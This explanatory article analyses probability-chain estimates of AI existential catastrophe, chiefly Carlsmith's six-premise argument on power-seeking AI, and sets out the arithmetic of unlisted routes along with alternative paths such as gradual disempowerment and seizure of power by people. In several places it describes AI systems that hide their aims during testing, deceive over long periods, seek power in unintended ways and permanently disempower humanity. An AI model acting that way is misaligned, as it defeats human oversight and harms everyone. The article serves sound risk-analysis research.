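# Unlisted routes and catch-all terms in estimates of AI catastrophe

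## What a probability chain counts and what it leaves out

Estimates of AI catastrophe risk try to quantify the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity's future or permanently cripple it. Definitions of the catastrophe vary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts three outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future while people live on. No such catastrophe has happened, so no one can estimate its frequency from historical records, as insurers can with floods. Many authors instead use a probability chain. They list the steps that would lead to the catastrophe, judge how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. A well-known example is the six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith,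 2021), which concerns AI systems that gain or keep power over people in ways their makers did not intend.

The multiplication is valid, but the product is only the probability that every listed step happens. A catastrophe might still happen if one of the steps fails.

### Why the steps multiply

A conditional probability is the chance of one event on the supposition that another event occurs. Mathematicians write it P(B | A), "the probability of B given A". If A happens in half of all cases, and B happens in 40% of those, then both happen in 20% of cases. That is the product rule:

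P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

A further event brings in a further factor, conditional on everything before it. Take a chain of three steps, with numbers invented for illustration:

1. Developers build AI systems capable enough to overpower humanity: 50%.
2. Given step 1, some of these systems seek power that their makers did not intend them to have: 40%.
3. Given steps 1 and 2, people fail to stop them, and a catastrophe follows: 30%.

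In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely futures, step 1 happens in 500, step 2 in 200 of those 500, and step 3 in 60 of those 200. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

The rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on the earlier steps, but it does not require the steps to be independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about their own two-factor version. If two events each have a 50% chance and always occur together, their joint probability is 50%, but multiplying the two stand-alone figures gives 25%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models assume independence. They think the assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is useful for writing malicious software, for example, is probably also useful for evading detection. Some critics add that people who work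 through many steps tend to get too low a product, a criticism known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Both criticisms concern errors in the step probabilities, but the product can fall short of the total probability of catastrophe even when every step probability is correct.

### The rest of the total

In the example, the three steps all happen in 60 futures and at least one fails in the other 940. The product equals the probability of catastrophe only if none of those 940 ends in catastrophe. Multiplying makes every factor necessary, since a single zero makes the product zero. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who imposes this restriction needs to give a specific justification for it.

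To find the total, sort the 940 futures by the first step that fails. Each future has exactly one first failure, so the groups do not overlap and their contributions simply add. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the step probabilities. Write c₁ for the chance of catastrophe given that step 1 fails, c₂ for the chance given that step 1 holds and step 2 fails, and c₃ for the chance given that steps 1 and 2 hold and step 3 fails. Then:

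P(catastrophe) = p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)c₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)c₂ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)c₃

A longer chain has one such extra term for every step. These terms add up to the remainder, the probability of catastrophe by unlisted routes. An unlisted route is a way the same catastrophe can happen when at least one step of the chain is false.

In the example, catastrophe could still happen if any of the steps fails. AI might never become capable enough to overpower anyone, but people might hand over so many decisions to weaker systems that they can never take them back (step 1 fails). The systems might be capable and obedient, and a small group of people might use them to seize control for good (step 2 fails). Or people might stop the power-seeking systems, but the fight might do damage from which civilization never recovers (step 3 fails). Suppose the chances of catastrophe in the three groups are 1%, 5% and 10%.

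| First step to fail | Futures out of 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Step 2 | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Step 3 | 140 | 10% | 14 |
| None | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 94 |

The total is 9.4%, against a product of 6%. More than a third of the risk lies outside the chain, even though catastrophe is unlikely in every group where the chain breaks. This remainder is large because it covers 940 futures, although their average chance of catastrophe is only about 3.6%. If the product had been 60%, the same 3.6% chance across the other 400 futures would have added about 14 catastrophes to 600, a difference few readers would care about. The remainder therefore matters most when the product is small, which is also when readers are most likely to find the product reassuring.

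The chain's count also depends on how narrowly an author describes the steps. Suppose someone replaces step 2 with the more specific claim that some systems hide their aims during testing and then seek power. If this is true in 100 of the 200 futures that satisfied the old step 2, and step 3 is just as likely as before, the chain counts 30 catastrophes instead of 60. The total is still 94, because the other 30 have moved into the remainder. Two authors who agree completely about the world could therefore publish very different probabilities for their chains. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) faced a trade-off of this kind when modeling AI-assisted cyberattacks. Smaller steps are easier for experts to estimate, but specifying pathways inevitably misses some possibilities that an expert's overall judgment might have included.

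Sienicki and Sienicki use a shorter version of the same accounting. They multiply the probability of a civilization-scale disaster by the probability that the disaster leads to one of their three permanent outcomes. Then they add a separate term for permanent outcomes that occur without such a disaster, such as a gradual loss of human influence. They write that an author may drop this term only by explicitly assuming that its probability is zero. They give no figures for any term in the equation.

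*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes a similar-looking but distinct correction, for the chance that a risk estimate rests on a flawed argument. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. This kind of doubt raises very low estimates but, as Ord and colleagues note, lowers very high ones. Accounting for unlisted routes can't lower an estimate if the step probabilities are right, because no term in the remainder can be negative and the total is therefore never below the product.

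### Routes, safeguards and scope

People who say an estimate "leaves things out" may mean any of three things. Only one of these, unlisted routes to catastrophe, makes the total probability higher than the product of the probabilities in the chain.

An unlisted safeguard is a way of avoiding catastrophe that the estimate does not name. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions nuclear plant models that assume no help from the main feedwater system, part of the plant's normal water supply, when something upsets normal operation. If the system would help, the calculated risk is too high. In the AI example, suppose whoever estimated step 3 at 30% forgot about an international agreement to shut down dangerous systems, and that the agreement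 would work in 20 of the 60 futures. The right figure for step 3 is then 20%, and the product falls from 6% to 4%. The total falls slightly less, from 9.4% to 7.6%, because 10% of those 20 futures still end in catastrophe by another route.

That correction is right only if the 30% ignored the agreement. A well-judged conditional probability already allows for everything that might prevent the step, whether or not anyone has named it. If an expert thinks "people usually find some way to stop this sort of thing" and answers 30%, subtracting unnamed safeguards again would count them twice. Missing safeguards are thus errors in the numbers, which better judgment can fix without changing the list of steps. Unlisted routes need an extra term, because however carefully an author judges the three steps, the product leaves out any catastrophe in which one of them fails.

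A scope exclusion is a kind of catastrophe that the author deliberately leaves out because it falls outside the question. Jackson and colleagues, for instance, cover only catastrophic misuse (cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) and parts of the problem of losing control of AI, and they set aside job losses and algorithmic bias. Such exclusions are legitimate. If the question in the example is about power-seeking AI alone, the answer should leave out the 5 catastrophes from handing over decisions and the 15 from a human seizure of control. It should still include the 14 in which people win a ruinous fight, which the chain misses even though they fall within the question. Adding these to the 60 that the chain counts gives 74 in 1,000. It is a mistake, however, to quote a figure for power-seeking AI as the risk from AI in general.

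Omissions also differ in whether the analyst thought of the missing item. Drouin and colleagues separate contributors to risk that analysts know about but do not model from contributors that nobody has recognized. A plant's analysts may know that earthquakes start fires but leave such fires out because they lack the resources to model them or expect them to add little risk. They can address the omission by adding the fires to the model, or by calculating an upper limit on their contribution and showing that it is small. No one can calculate an upper limit for a mechanism that no one has thought of, so the guidance relies on other protections for those, such as safety margins.

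The same division applies to AI. If an author considers a human seizure of power and drops it as improbable, others can dispute that judgment. They have no specific judgment to dispute when the omission is an unknown unknown, a possibility that nobody making the estimate has thought of. An author can only make a general allowance for such possibilities with a catch-all term, an explicit "other" entry for whatever the named entries miss. The standard version in risk modeling is a "leak" term, which stands for causes outside the model. Murray and colleagues set their leak term to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that it is important and that they have not included every path.

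### All of the conditions, or any of them

A chain is a conjunctive model, in which the catastrophe happens only if all the conditions hold, so the probability of catastrophe can be no higher than that of the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the probability can be no lower than that of the most likely condition. The entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives Carlsmith's argument as an example of a conjunctive model and the AI researcher Nate Soares's view of AI risk as a disjunctive one.

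Whether a model of catastrophe is conjunctive or disjunctive can matter more than any of its input numbers. Take four independent conditions, each with a 10% chance. If disaster needs all four (a conjunctive model), its probability is 0.1⁴, or one in ten thousand. If any one is enough (a disjunctive model), survival requires escaping all four, so the model is conjunctive for survival. The probability of escaping all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which leaves a risk of about 34%. Adding the four figures would give 40%, because it overcounts futures in which two or more conditions hold.

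Dependence also matters here, and it brings the two models' estimates closer together. If the four conditions always occur together, the risk is 10% in both models. So when conditions tend to occur together, assuming independence makes a conjunctive estimate too low and a disjunctive one too high. Murray and colleagues assume independence when they combine an attacker's alternative routes, but they calculate a step shared by two routes only once.

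Both kinds of model are simplifications, as the EA Forum entry says. A real disaster might occur if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 does. Engineers represent such combinations with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and works back to its causes, joining them with AND and OR gates. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for catastrophes caused by AI far more capable than people. A probability chain with a remainder is a small fault tree in which an OR gate has the listed steps on one branch and everything else on the other.

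A disjunctive list can miss routes just as a chain can, and adding branches does not guarantee that it is complete. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they model only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help someone compare two safety measures, but it is much less useful to a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough, since that decision depends on how high the risk might be.

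Someone making a default-presumption argument starts with a high probability that building very powerful AI will lead to catastrophe, without listing the steps, and lowers it only for specific, good reasons to expect survival. A probability chain, by contrast, counts only the catastrophes that its listed steps lead to.

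## Carlsmith's six premises and his allowance for other routes

In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. The report includes a chain of probabilities and a rough allowance for the catastrophes that the chain misses. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was trying to decide how much weight to give to risks from advanced AI.

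The premises concern what he calls APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what it could do with power over people. The first two columns below give Carlsmith's premises and probabilities. The third applies the first-failure method from the previous section to those probabilities.

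| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Chance that it is the first to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 35.0% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 13.0% |
| 3. APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 31.2% |
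| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 8.1% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.3% |
| All six hold | | 5.1% |

The product of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which he rounds to 5%. He has since raised his estimate.

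The 65% for premise 1 comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't argue for in the report. He doubts premise 2 a little because collections of specialized systems might do most of the tasks that seem to need a planning agent. He doubts premise 3 more. A dangerous system might look attractive because it hides its aims, but he considers that a fairly specific behavior that developers will be watching for. On premise 4, he expects smaller failures to come first and provoke some response. For premise 5, a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still far less severe than the end of human control.

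### What the allowance covers

Carlsmith lists several ways a many-step argument can mislead. One is that the conclusion might be true even if some premises are false. He concedes that this applies to his own argument, and writes that estimates based on his premises are lower bounds even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. A footnote gives three examples. Developers might unintentionally deploy dangerous APS systems that didn't look attractive to deploy. They might build and deploy APS systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of scientific curiosity. Or systems that don't qualify as APS might seek power.

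Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, then says he would probably raise the result "maybe by a percentage point or two" to cover other routes. He calls this adjustment "especially unprincipled" and adds that differences this small are in the noise anyway.

The bound holds only if the six probabilities are right, so it doesn't establish that the risk is at least 5%. If the correct probability for premise 3 were 10% instead of 40%, the product would be 1.3%, and the total could easily be below 5% even with every other route included.

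The extra points don't cover everything that could go wrong with AI. In another footnote, Carlsmith excludes from his scope catastrophes that don't center on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI empowers people in the wrong ways or misaligned systems do terminal damage without seeking power. Anything that happens after 2070 is also out of scope.

Readers objected to the narrow scope in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), the EA Forum post in which Carlsmith announced the report. One warned that an author can shrink an estimate by defining the risk narrowly, and that readers may then feel safer than they should unless the author also estimates AI risk in general. Another observed that ten of the eleven ways Carlsmith describes for AI systems to gain power would work just as well for a small group of people with advanced AI. Carlsmith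 answered that misuse worried him too, but that he wanted to focus on misalignment and would mostly leave comparing the two for another time.

A third commenter accepted the scope but disputed the number. Even with the allowance, he wrote, Carlsmith was about 94% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. In reply, Carlsmith considered which premises could be false in a future that still ends in catastrophe. He thought that premise 1 requires fairly little and that premises 4 to 6 hold in basically any scenario of the kind in question, so premises 2 and 3 were the most likely to be false. He doubted that catastrophes in which premise 2 or 3 was false made up more than, say, 50% of the risk, and he asked the critic to describe any that did. He had not yet heard of candidates that could plausibly account for more than two-thirds.

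His own third example doesn't quite fit this reply. If weaker systems can seek power successfully, they might do so even if APS systems never become feasible, which would make premise 1 false. The probability that premise 1 is false is 35%, so even a 1% risk in that case would add about a third of a percentage point to the total risk.

### What one or two points imply

Carlsmith gives no calculation for the allowance, but his premises make it possible to work out how dangerous he takes the other futures to be. The probability that premise 2 is the first to fail is 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13, and for premise 3 it is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.312, for a total of 0.442. If all of the extra risk lies in these futures, an allowance of one percentage point implies a risk of 0.01 / 0.442, or 2.3%, within them, and an allowance of two points implies 4.5%.

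For comparison, when premises 1 to 3 hold, his numbers give a risk of 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 25%. So he treats the failure of premise 2 or 3 as cutting the risk by a factor of five to eleven. This fits his remark that he would feel "a *lot* less worried", at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one or more premises were false.

| Risk if premise 2 or 3 is the first to fail | Points added | Total risk | Share of the total outside the six premises |
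|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 1.0 | 6.1% | 16% |
| 4.5% | 2.0 | 7.1% | 28% |
| 10% | 4.4 | 9.6% | 46% |
| 11.6% | 5.1 | 10.3% | 50% |
| 23% | 10.3 | 15.4% | 67% |

At 10% the total nearly doubles, although nine out of ten of those futures would still avoid catastrophe. That figure isn't obviously too high. If premise 3 is false, building a safe system isn't much harder than building a dangerous one, but developers still have to make the effort. One forum commenter asked about people who build powerful AI without taking even the precautions that are in their own interest, in a world where everyone else finds alignment easy.

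The allowance makes up 16 to 28% of the adjusted total, well under the 50% that Carlsmith gave as a rough ceiling. The figures are consistent because the ceiling wasn't his best guess, but it would have allowed him to add five percentage points, and he added one or two.

The last row of the table supports his skepticism about larger shares. For two-thirds of the risk to come from outside the premises, futures in which premise 2 or 3 fails would have to be almost as dangerous as those in which both hold (23% versus 25%). Someone who believes that should conclude that premises 2 and 3 hardly affect the risk, and should probably drop them from the argument.

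All of this is small compared with Carlsmith's uncertainty about the premises themselves. When he tried low and high values for them, the product ranged from about 0.1% to 40%, according to the footnote he quotes in his forum reply, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Those tests varied only the six probabilities, so the range doesn't include any risk from other routes. Adding one percentage point for those routes would make little difference at 40%, but at 0.1% it would make up over nine-tenths of the total.

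### Later figures

In May 2022 Carlsmith added two notes saying that his estimate had risen to over 10%. He didn't say which probabilities had changed, or whether the new figure included other routes. In the introduction, he updates an estimate for scenarios in which all six premises are true, but in the section on probabilities he gives an overall figure for catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which should include other routes. Doubling the probability of premise 3 to 80% would raise the product to 10.3%. The total would also be 10.3% if all six probabilities stayed the same and the risk when premise 2 or 3 fails were 11.6%.

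He later cut the report to less than half its length for a chapter in Oxford University Press' *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). The chapter's conclusion, which Carlsmith quotes in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, again gives a risk "greater than 10%", but for a slightly different event. He estimates the chance that he will live to see AI systems permanently disempower humanity against its will, so his lifetime replaces the 2070 deadline and premise 6 drops out.

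His most recent figure is in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology being built by AI companies like Anthropic will destroy the entire future of the human species. He attaches no date to this figure, doesn't divide it among premises or routes, and doesn't explicitly limit it to power-seeking. The 2021 report is therefore still the only place where he gives a number for what his premises miss.

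*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) takes the six premises from the chapter but states them without probabilities and without making each conditional on the ones before, so probabilities for them couldn't simply be multiplied. Thorstad doesn't need to multiply them, because he is disputing the support for premises 3 and 4. Both rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He argues that leading defenses don't establish this in a form strong enough to predict the disempowerment of humanity. If he is right, the allowance for other routes should shrink along with the probabilities of those premises, because every route within Carlsmith's scope also requires AI systems that seek power on a catastrophic scale.

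### Restating the premises

Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument in terms of good outcomes instead of bad ones. He hoped this would counter framing effects but doubted that it did much. In the six-premise version, there is a 35% chance that APS systems don't become feasible and, if they do, a 20% chance that strong incentives are absent. The remaining four premises have a 60%, 35%, 60% and 5% chance of failing, each if the earlier premises hold. Together, these imply about a 95% chance of avoiding the scenario.

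The 95% is only the chance that at least one premise fails, and some futures in which a premise fails could still include a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Of 1,000 futures, 51 satisfy all six premises and 949 don't, and the positive wording doesn't change that division. Carlsmith's extra one or two percentage points for other routes represent 10 to 20 of the 949, so by his own allowance the chance of avoiding catastrophe by any route is about 93 or 94%. His label for the 95% is accurate, since it refers to avoiding "scenarios like the one discussed in the report". Positive wording might still lead someone to choose different probabilities, but it can't add a route that the premises exclude.

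Removing a premise can. The appendix also has a version with three premises:

1. APS systems become feasible (65%).
2. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy (35%).
3. Deployed misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe (20%).

The shorter version drops the premise about incentives, so a catastrophe that begins with scientific curiosity now counts, provided the other premises hold. Every future that satisfies the six premises also satisfies the three in the shorter version, so the shorter version should give a probability at least as high. Instead, it gives 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%, against 5.1% for the longer one. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%, which is reasonable for such tentative estimates, but comparing them can't show how much risk the incentives premise excluded.

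### The opposite doubt

Carlsmith also has reasons to think his estimate might be too high. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also worries that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it.

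Carlsmith says he has tried, hazily, to incorporate such doubts about specific visions into the six probabilities. The allowance for other routes is a separate addition that readers can see and dispute, but these doubts are already included in the 5%. Readers can't tell how much these doubts lowered the figure, and anyone who discounts it again for the same reason may be counting them twice.

The two corrections don't cancel out. If doubt about specific visions halves the product, from 5.1% to 2.6%, the other 2.6 points move to futures in which some premise fails. If the risk in those futures is the 2.3 to 4.5% implied by the allowance, only about a tenth of a point returns as catastrophe by another route, and the rest goes to futures without a catastrophe.

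In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) argued that catastrophe would require something more specific than the six premises suggest, either long-running deception by many AI systems at once or "foom", an extremely rapid jump in one system's capabilities. Otherwise, he thought, competition among many AI systems and human institutions would keep any dangerous one in check, much as it does with powerful countries and companies. Carlsmith answered that neither condition is necessary. If nobody knows how to build aligned systems that can compete with misaligned ones, the misaligned systems could push humanity aside while still competing with each other. They disagree here about how likely premise 5 is, which Aschenbrenner put at 20%, half of Carlsmith's figure, and their exchange leaves open what happens when premise 2 or 3 fails.

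### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy published reviews of the draft by twelve people, including Aschenbrenner. The reviewers had little opportunity to add an allowance for other routes, since they were asked on the review form for the probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. Nine of them gave figures for every premise, and eight of those nine had an overall figure within a percentage point of the product of their six figures.

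The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities for the premises multiply to 44% but who gave 65% overall. He also worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so the gap may not be an allowance for other routes. Nate Soares merged the premises into three and arrived at more than 77%. He made the premise about alignment difficulty conditional only on timelines, and no longer on strong incentives.

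Only the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a separate, wider figure. He put the six premises together at 30% and predicted 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. The extra 5 to 10 points are 14 to 25% of his total, close to Carlsmith's share. Lifland had pointed out that developers might deploy systems that don't even look attractive, a route within Carlsmith's scope. But his extra points cover more than Carlsmith's allowance does, because "any" catastrophe also includes misuse, which is outside that scope.

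Rohin Shah, who summarized the report in the Alignment Newsletter, described the 5% as a lower bound and reported the extra couple of percentage points. His own estimate for catastrophe "through the argument in this post" was 3%, later closer to 4%, and he added nothing for catastrophe by other means.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave a very similar survey to its superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events. The results are in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023). Their median probabilities for the six premises were 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40%, and their median probability that all six were true was 1%.

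Multiplying the six medians gives only 0.2%, but the gap between that and the overall estimate isn't evidence of an allowance for other routes. The overall question still covered only worlds where every premise holds, and the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 10% and 90%, 90% and 10%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%.

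The superforecasters also answered a question that didn't mention the premises. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of 2.4%. Some of the difference from 1% could be catastrophe by routes outside the premises, but the question also covers 130 more years and uses a different threshold for AI capability, so the difference can't be used to estimate the risk from those routes.

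The effect of an allowance for other routes on these lower estimates depends on which premises make them low. The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith in premises 1 to 3. Their estimates are low because they doubt premises 4 to 6, which by Carlsmith's account nearly any catastrophe from power-seeking AI would have to satisfy. Their medians imply a risk of 0.5% if premises 1 to 3 all hold, compared with 25% for Carlsmith. If the failure of premise 2 or 3 reduced the 0.5% in the same proportion as in his estimate, other routes would add only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

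Thorstad, who also reviewed the draft, gave premise 2 a probability of 20% and premise 3 a probability of 0.1%. His six figures multiply to 0.00002%. He assigns a probability of about three-quarters to futures where premise 2 or 3 is the first to fail. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in those futures would more than quadruple his total.

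## Routes to catastrophe that the six premises do not describe

In a footnote, Carlsmith names three ways a catastrophe could happen even if not all six of his premises are true, and describes each in a single clause. Other authors have described further routes at length. Whether any of these routes should raise his 5% estimate depends on which premise can be false while the catastrophe still happens, and on whether it is the kind of catastrophe he set out to estimate.

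He considers only power-seeking AI before 2070, and he counts unintended power-seeking only if it comes from problems with the system's objectives. A route that meets these conditions but breaks a premise belongs to his remainder, while a route that doesn't meet them is a scope exclusion.

| Route | Earliest premise that can be false | Where it ends | In Carlsmith's remainder? |
|---|---|---|---|
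| Accumulating harms | 1 | Civilization collapses | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | 3 | Nearly everyone loses power to AI systems | No |
| Seizure of power by people | 1 | A small group rules permanently | No |
| Aligned systems that seek power in combination | 3 | Nearly everyone loses power to AI systems | Yes |
| Systems without strategic awareness | 1 | Loss of power, or terminal damage | Only if they seek power |
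| Mistakes by well-meaning AI | 3 | Loss of power, or terminal damage | Only if the mistake creates a power-seeking system |

### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. In a decisive catastrophe, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by extremely capable AI kills everyone or permanently cripples humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many less severe disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a fairly modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

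She sets her example in 2040. Fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals exploit networked household devices, and governments of every kind watch their citizens, who have learned to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Order is harder to restore because people no longer trust what they read. AI systems in health care and communications start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

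No AI system in this story has to seek power for itself, and the systems involved could fall short of the capabilities in premise 1. Carlsmith would therefore exclude it. He also argues that such cases are less worrying because a system that isn't seeking power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people try to stop it. But Kasirzadeh's scenario suggests that even if no machine resists, people may fail to correct the problem because the earlier damage has weakened the institutions needed to correct it.

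Her case that such a collapse would be permanent is weaker. She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains why a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which would make the collapse existential.

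### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe in which nothing has to collapse. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people. Labor income is about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on that income, is about 70%. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers.

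AI could remove these needs one at a time. Firms that replace workers and managers with faster, cheaper systems outcompete firms that don't. As wages shrink, people also lose influence as consumers. States collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from citizens, which gives them less reason to listen to citizens, much as in states that live on oil money. Using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. For example, if the government supports everyone who has lost a job, those people have an income again but now rely on a state that doesn't need them.

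In the milder version, people stay comfortable and lose only their ability to steer society. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of this could happen while each AI system does what its operators ask. So premise 3, that aligned systems are much harder to build, can be false, and no system has to seek power as premise 4 requires. The outcome is still very close to the one in premise 5, since nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. Carlsmith's scope excludes this route only because the loss isn't caused by AI systems seeking power.

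The routes that the six premises describe can be hard to distinguish from those they leave out. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include AI systems that make people more reliant on them, and he notes that a misaligned system might gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. Two futures could look identical from the outside for decades, even though the six premises describe only the one in which the systems are working toward control.

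One could also dispute premise 6 for the milder version. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI imposes on people, and he allows that sharing power with AI might be right if humanity chose it knowingly. In gradual disempowerment, people make thousands of small choices without ever choosing the result. Whether a comfortable life without control counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of the future's value comes from people directing it.

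Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and depict societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He points out that people have often shaped, limited or refused technologies that looked unstoppable. The objection overstates what Kulveit et al. leave out. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, while automated security forces could stop protests early. These are reasons resistance might fail, but they don't establish how often it would. The objection is a good reason to give the route a lower probability, but not zero.

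Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to provoke serious social conflict, possibly before anyone builds it. That conflict might halt the slide toward disempowerment, but it might also do lasting damage, even if premise 1 never comes true.

### Seizure of power by people

A would-be dictator normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or leak documents. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go badly, points out that AI systems built to obey would do none of this. It adds that legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, and might be unable to check a government that acts at machine speed. Automated surveillance would help such a government stop unrest before it spread, and income from AI would free it from relying on taxpayers,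 which would leave the population with little bargaining power.

Here the AI does what the people in charge of it want, so premises 3 and 4 can both be false. Better alignment could help the dictator by making the systems more dependable. Premise 1 can also be false, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness that the system lacks. Carlsmith explicitly excludes this route.

Much of it would also fall outside a broader estimate of existential risk. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* covers outcomes that are very bad for the United States or for humanity, including the loss of democracy in one country. A national dictatorship is an existential catastrophe only if it drastically and permanently narrows the future of humanity as a whole. To do that, it would probably have to control or outlast every rival.

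One mixed case does fall within Carlsmith's scope. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, note that people might deliberately give AI systems power-seeking goals. As long as such a system serves its designer, this is a human seizure of power. If it then takes power from the designer too, its power-seeking is no longer what the designer intended. This could happen even if aligned systems were easy to build, since the designer wasn't trying to build a harmless one.

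### Aligned systems in combination

Carlsmith's premises already cover the case of many competing misaligned systems. He thinks such systems could leave people like chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human rules the world. A case in which each system is aligned is harder to fit under the premises.

Carlsmith describes a company that automates its long-term strategy with several simple systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together the systems pursue higher earnings, though none of them does so alone. If the first system generates a plan that would give the company a hold over its regulator, and the third fails to predict that the judges would object, the combination gains power that nobody meant it to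 have.

If one company designed the whole arrangement, it has built a misaligned system, and the premises describe the case well enough. But the parts could belong to different companies, none of which planned the combination. Each company might find its own part easy to align, which would make premise 3 false, and the combination could still seek power. This case belongs in the remainder. It also fits Carlsmith's definition poorly, because nobody designed the combination and so it can't violate its designer's intentions.

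This differs from gradual disempowerment because the combination acts like an agent, in that it makes plans and would make new ones if people got in the way. Carlsmith doesn't give this route a probability, but he writes that he would feel substantially better about the situation if developers could reliably align AI systems with the people who design them.

### Systems without strategic awareness

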